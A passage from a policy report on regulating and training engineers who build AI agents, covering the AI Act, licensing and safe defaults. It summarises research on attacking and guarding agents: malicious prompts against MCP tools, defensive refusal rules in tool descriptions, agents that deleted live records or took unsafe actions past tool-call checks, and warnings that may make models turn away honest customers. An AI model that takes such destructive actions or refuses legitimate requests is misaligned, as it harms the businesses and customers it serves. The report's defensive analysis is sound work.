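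| Text | Who it addresses | What it expects on competence | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that build or use AI | Support for AI literacy, with no set level | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Competent overseers who can intervene | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model providers | Documentation for firms that build on their models | Yes, since August 2025 |
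| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Accountable people and informed users | No |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI | Security training suited to each role | No |
| NIST's work on agents | Mainly security teams and developers | Mostly technical controls | Not for most private firms |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | General AI literacy | No |

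### If an inspector came to the shop

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU and Amira built its refund agent, which uses an administrator's account. An inspector could use Article 4 to ask about her training. The joint guidance suggests further questions about the agent itself.

| What the inspector could ask for | Basis | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and contents of Amira's AI training | Article 4 | She attended a good course |
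| An explanation of why the training suited her job | Article 4 | Whether the shop considered that she handles payments |
| A list of what the agent's accounts can do, and the date someone last reviewed it | Joint guidance | The agent can delete every order |
| The approved list of outside tools and their versions | Joint guidance | Whether she checked the MCP server before connecting it |
| Results of attack tests and a practice shutdown | Joint guidance | Whether she has tried to break the agent and knows how to stop it |

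The shop could answer the first two questions perfectly and still have a dangerous agent, but the third would expose the problem. An inspector could learn even more by asking Amira to explain why the agent needs each permission on the list. If she noticed the mistake while explaining, she probably had the knowledge but had never been prompted to use it.

Only the training questions follow directly from a binding duty on competence. The other three would more likely come from a large customer, an insurer or the shop's own auditor. A data protection authority might also ask the third, because data protection law requires appropriate security for customers' records. So Amira's account could already put the shop in breach of the law, even though no law sets a standard for her skill.

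### Proposals to regulate downstream developers

Some researchers have considered placing duties directly on firms that adapt models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model. Modification includes retraining the model and scaffolding it, which means writing software around the model to structure its work, for example to turn it into an agent. The paper does not cover firms that use a model as it is.

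Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, make model providers guard against risky modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. They recommend starting with duties on model providers and voluntary guidance, then adding direct regulation if serious harm continues.

The direct regulation they sketch is narrow. It would cover only developers who modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or there are other reasons to believe the modification could create unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register with an authority, then show that the risk was acceptable or that they had effectively reduced it.

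Amira, the refund agent's engineer, would count as a downstream developer, but these duties would almost certainly not apply to her because she hasn't weakened the model's safeguards or made it better at anything dangerous. The sketch is meant for someone who, for example, removes a model's refusal to help with chemical weapons. Its other possible thresholds, such as computing power used or number of employees, wouldn't cover her agent either. A one-person firm with an administrator's key can do more damage to a shop than a large firm with a read-only account. To cover agents like hers, a law would need to depend on what an agent can do, such as moving money or deleting records.

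Cost is a serious objection to a broader law. If compliance cost £10,000 whatever the firm's size, that would be £2,000 per engineer in a firm with five engineers and £20 in a firm with 500. Williams and colleagues warn that small firms might leave the market, or ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. Authorities would struggle to check everyone. If four million people have put agents into production, which is the low end of the earlier estimate, handling their registrations at half an hour each would take two million hours. That is more than a year's work for 1,100 people, not including time to inspect the agents.

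It may also be unfair to make people responsible for a model they can't examine. A developer can damage a model's safeguards by accident, even by retraining it on harmless data, and may lack the access needed to find or repair the damage. This is a good objection to requiring the shop to prove that a rented model is safe, but a much weaker one to requiring it to restrict the agent's accounts, which the shop controls and can check without knowing how the model was trained.

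The case for regulation also depends on how much harm occurs. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verified examples of harm caused by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". Wang and colleagues have since documented many cases of agents causing real harm. Many of these agents would count as modified models under Williams and colleagues' broad definition, but some came from model providers, and the faults often lay in permissions and databases. The newer evidence therefore supports rules about what agents can access more than rules about changing models.

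Voluntary guidance could gain some legal force without new legislation. If the refund agent leaked customers' addresses and the customers sued, a court might consult official guidance when deciding whether the shop had taken reasonable care. This would favour Ben, whose agent has a read-only account. But customers would first have to discover the leak and prove its cause, and the shop holds most of the evidence.

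### Should engineers need a licence?

A government could go further and require individual engineers to hold a licence. In 2013, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that US states use to license engineers, added a software engineering exam. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

Most software engineers had little reason to apply for a licence. US states generally require one for people who offer engineering services to the public, but many exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. Candidates also typically needed four years of suitable experience, often under a licensed engineer, and very few licensed engineers worked in software. The demand for Claude certificates among consultants suggests that engineers will take exams if work depends on the result.

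The American experience is therefore good evidence that a voluntary licence can fail for lack of demand, but it is little evidence about a compulsory one, which would have plenty of candidates. A compulsory licence would have to cover millions of people, including many who don't think of themselves as engineers, and a shop could still hire an unlicensed developer in another country. The exam would also need to identify people who build safe agents, but no existing test has been shown to do that, and Amira would probably get a licence because she did so well on the written test.

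A narrower scheme might work better. Bridge plans often need a licensed engineer's seal, and a law could similarly require a licensed person to approve any agent that moves large sums or changes medical records. But a bridge changes little after approval, while a provider can update an agent's model overnight. The licensed person could vouch for the agent's accounts and payment limits, which stay the same when the model changes, but not for everything the new model might do. Legislators could also require those limits directly, and a cap on refunds would protect the shop whether or not its engineer had passed an exam.

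## Can safer defaults do what training cannot?

The companies that write agent software could build in limits like these without waiting for a law. A safe default is a setting that protects an application unless the engineer deliberately changes it. If every new agent started with a read-only account, the shop would be safe from Amira's mistake even if she had never heard of least privilege, because she would have to do extra work to give her agent more access.

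### What experiments on ordinary software found

The case for safe defaults comes from research on how programmers use other people's code. They often copy a working example and keep its settings, so whoever designs the tool and writes the examples makes many of the security decisions. *Usable Security for an IoT OS* (2022) summarises ten principles that Green and Smith developed for encryption tools, including that the defaults should be safe and that programmers should be able to use the tools without expertise or documentation.

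In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested how much design matters by giving each of 256 Python developers, recruited through GitHub, one of five encryption libraries to use for common tasks. Simpler libraries could make code more secure, because developers can't pick an insecure setting that a library doesn't offer. But even developers with a simple library struggled when it had poor documentation, no examples or no secure way to store keys. An agent framework could fail in the same way if it made refunds easy to cap but didn't provide a secure place to store the payment key.

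A safe option does little good if developers have to look for it. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, ran an earlier password storage experiment with 20 computer science students, again asking only half of them for security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords securely, and half used a framework without one. Students who weren't asked for security stored the passwords as plain text, whichever framework they had. With only five students in each combination, the experiment can't measure the size of any effect, but it shows that developers may not use a secure function even when their framework provides one.

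Spring's function was not a safe default, because developers had to opt in to it. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that protected passwords unless developers opted out, and found none, probably because it is hard to stop a developer from saving ordinary text. They also describe Finifter and Wagner's analysis of web applications that nine professional teams built for an earlier contest. Automatic protections generally prevented vulnerabilities, but the teams did not use their frameworks' password features.

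### How agent products are set up at the start

Agent products differ widely in what they allow by default. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 of them as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and system cards. The table covers the coding agents Codex (OpenAI) and Claude Code (Anthropic), and the framework LangChain.

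| Product | Permissions | Human approval | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Can change files in its workspace, with no network access | Needed when an action would leave the sandbox | Sandbox enforced by the operating system |
| Claude Code | Allows common actions and restricts riskier ones | Needed for each shell command, unless the user picks "always allow" | Sandbox that users can switch on or off |
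| LangChain | Whatever tools the engineer connects | Needed where the engineer's code calls for it | Limits enforced by the framework, not the operating system |

The coding agents protect more by default than LangChain does, with good reason. OpenAI knows that Codex will mostly edit one project's files, so it can block nearly everything else. LangChain's developers can't know whether an engineer is building a refund agent or a recipe finder, so they leave most of the limits to the engineer.

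Cloud platforms fall in between. Agents on Amazon's Bedrock inherit the access rules of the customer's AWS account, but the engineer has to attach guardrails separately. Google's Agent Development Kit handles credentials with OAuth scopes, which limit what a token can access. Wang, Li and Tian don't include logging among the five kinds of mechanism they compare. Logging may need less attention, since about nine in ten of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues examined already kept some kind of log.

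Wang, Li and Tian attribute every public incident in their collection, including Replit's deleted database, to open defaults. Those incidents can't establish how much riskier open defaults are unless we also know how many people use each kind of product. Wang, Alam and colleagues provide better evidence. They recreated the Replit accident and found that the agents stopped wiping live records when only the database setup changed.

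But a documented protection may not work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used agents similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Optional protections are also easy to skip. The first version of MCP didn't require authentication for remote servers. Most of the servers tested lacked OAuth, which Padilla takes as one sign that developers release them hastily, without a security review.

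### Putting warnings in tool descriptions

A default can also be text, such as the tool descriptions that an MCP server gives the model. Few of these descriptions mention security, so Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, which rewrites them without changing the server's code.

SpellSmith uses a tool's name, description and input fields to estimate what sensitive operation the tool performs, which inputs might carry hostile text and what kind of flaw could result. It then adds these estimates to the description, along with rules about which requests to refuse. For an order lookup tool, it might add that the tool queries a database and that the model should reject order numbers containing anything but digits. Finally, before each call, the model has to reconsider whether the request fits the tool's purpose, whether the user seems authorised and whether the inputs look dangerous.

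Shi and colleagues tested this with 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in 130 tools from 45 servers. They used only GPT-4o. The table shows the number of prompts that succeeded at least once, calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Tool description | Without the final check | With the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 506 | 25 |
| Adds a general warning about this class of flaw | 225 | 12 |
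| Adds a warning about the wrong flaw | 101 | 4 |
| Adds a warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 72 | 1 |

These are large reductions, but the third row casts doubt on the explanation that accurate descriptions help the model make better decisions. A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more cautious in general, which could also lead it to turn away honest customers. Shi and colleagues report no results for ordinary requests, so we don't know how often that would happen.

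The attackers used ten known techniques for getting around a model's safety training, but they didn't revise their prompts in response to the defence. This is an important limitation because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks on an email assistant rarely worked until the attacker could revise them. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may need the warnings less or respond to them differently.

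SpellSmith also doesn't remove any flaws. An attacker who can send requests straight to a server doesn't need to persuade the model, so the server's maintainer still has to repair the code. Of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, 37 made the flaw unexploitable. But repairs took an average of 37 days and changed about 200 lines of code, so a better description could be a useful stopgap.

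### AI assistants follow the code around them

AI now writes much of the code that downstream engineers release, so the code it writes without special instructions is effectively a default. That default isn't reliably secure. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found vulnerabilities in code from all seven popular models they tested, and rated most of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity.

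There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether coding assistants secure the agents they build. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from current models, but for ordinary software. The researchers took real C and C++ projects, removed code at the site of a known flaw, and asked a coding agent to fill the gap. Each project had two versions, and similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check in only one of them. There were 20 such pairs of versions, and each agent tried each version five times.

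GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code it could copy was secure, but in only 42 of 100 when that code was insecure. The average gap was 35 percentage points across five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3. The researchers had picked places where a mistake was likely and there was similar code to copy, so the gap on everyday work is probably smaller. The average gap was about 8 points in a second test, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 built the server side of web applications next to other applications they didn't need to read.

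When Sun and colleagues added one sentence telling the agent to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's results rose to 100 out of 100 with secure code nearby and 68 out of 100 with insecure code nearby. A more ordinary instruction, to follow the project's existing structure and style, widened the gap between the two conditions for all five models.

Sun and colleagues asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to review flawed code that the models had just written. Each model identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Without that request, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in about 12% of cases and the other two never did. An automatic review after every task therefore looks like a promising default for coding tools. But the researchers requested reviews only of code they knew was flawed, so it's unclear how many false alarms the models would raise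 about sound code.

If coding assistants treat agent code in the same way, Amira's mistake could spread. An assistant that finds her administrator's account in the refund agent may well use it again for the next agent. A company could benefit from this tendency by having engineers start from a copy of Ben's agent.

### What a default can't know

A payment company can refuse by default to refund more than the customer paid. But it can't tell whether a £400 refund needs review, because that amount would be normal for a sofa shop but alarming for a kettle shop. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that businesses should enforce their rules with fixed checks on tool calls instead of relying on a model's common sense, but someone at the business still has to know those rules and write them down.

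General-purpose checks seem to catch only some harmful actions. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own product, which examines each tool call before it runs. It considers the tool, the inputs, the user's request and the agent's reasoning, but none of these would reveal that the shop wants staff to approve refunds above £50. They ran 400 scenarios with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs without the check and 7.7% with it, or 7.1% when they could also revise their plan after a block. The check had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agents completed, so it may be worth having, but about two-thirds of the unsafe actions still went ahead.

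Approval requests can also become routine. Wang, Li and Tian say that asking Claude Code to reorganise an application's login code can trigger dozens of them. They compare these requests to browser security warnings, which they say people click through more than 90% of the time without reading. For this they cite a study of security analysts' views on alarms, and they haven't run any user studies of their own. The worry is still reasonable. If one refund in 500 is wrong and an employee reviews 50 a day, the employee will see a wrong one about every ten working days and be right to approve the other 499.

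People might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them. Wang, Li and Tian cite Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its approval requests by 84%. They also describe RTBAS, a research system that requests approval only for risky actions. In controlled tests it prevented every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

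People can also switch strict settings off, and they often have a reason to. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict policies based on common company restrictions. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167%. Agents tended to keep trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, instead of stopping early. Some IBM developers also worried that safeguards make agents less useful. A refund agent with four permitted actions would probably lose much less than a coding agent, because its job needs so little access.

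There is less evidence about how often people loosen the settings. Wang, Li and Tian write that users of strict products are the most likely to relax the settings and later forget, but give no figures. They show that many products make loosening them easy. Each click on "always allow" adds a permission, and only two of the 21 products had a way to narrow an agent's access again. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool both have a mode that skips all approvals.

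### Which decisions can move to the tool

Defaults work best for decisions that have the same right answer in almost every application. For example, no refund agent, recipe finder or booking assistant needs its payment key written into the code. Other decisions depend on the business, so the tool can offer a cautious starting point but can't fully make the decision.

| Decision | What the tool could do by default | What the engineer would still have to decide |
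|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Start every agent with a read-only account | Which records and actions the job needs |
| Approval | Pause before any action that moves money or deletes data | Where to set the threshold, and who knows enough to approve |
| Secrets | Keep keys in a vault, away from the code and the model | Which systems the agent should reach at all |
| Isolation | Use separate test data and block outside addresses | Which live data and addresses the agent needs |
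| Logging | Record every tool call | Who reads the log, and how long to keep customers' details |
| Spending limit | Refuse to start until someone sets a maximum | The amount |

With these defaults, Amira's first version would fail when it tried to pay a refund. Her next step would depend on which fix was easiest. If she could paste in the administrator's key, the default would only briefly delay her mistake. If the error message suggested a refund tool with a field for the maximum amount, the quickest fix would also be a safe one. She could still enter £1,000,000 to clear the error, so she would need to understand why the limit mattered.
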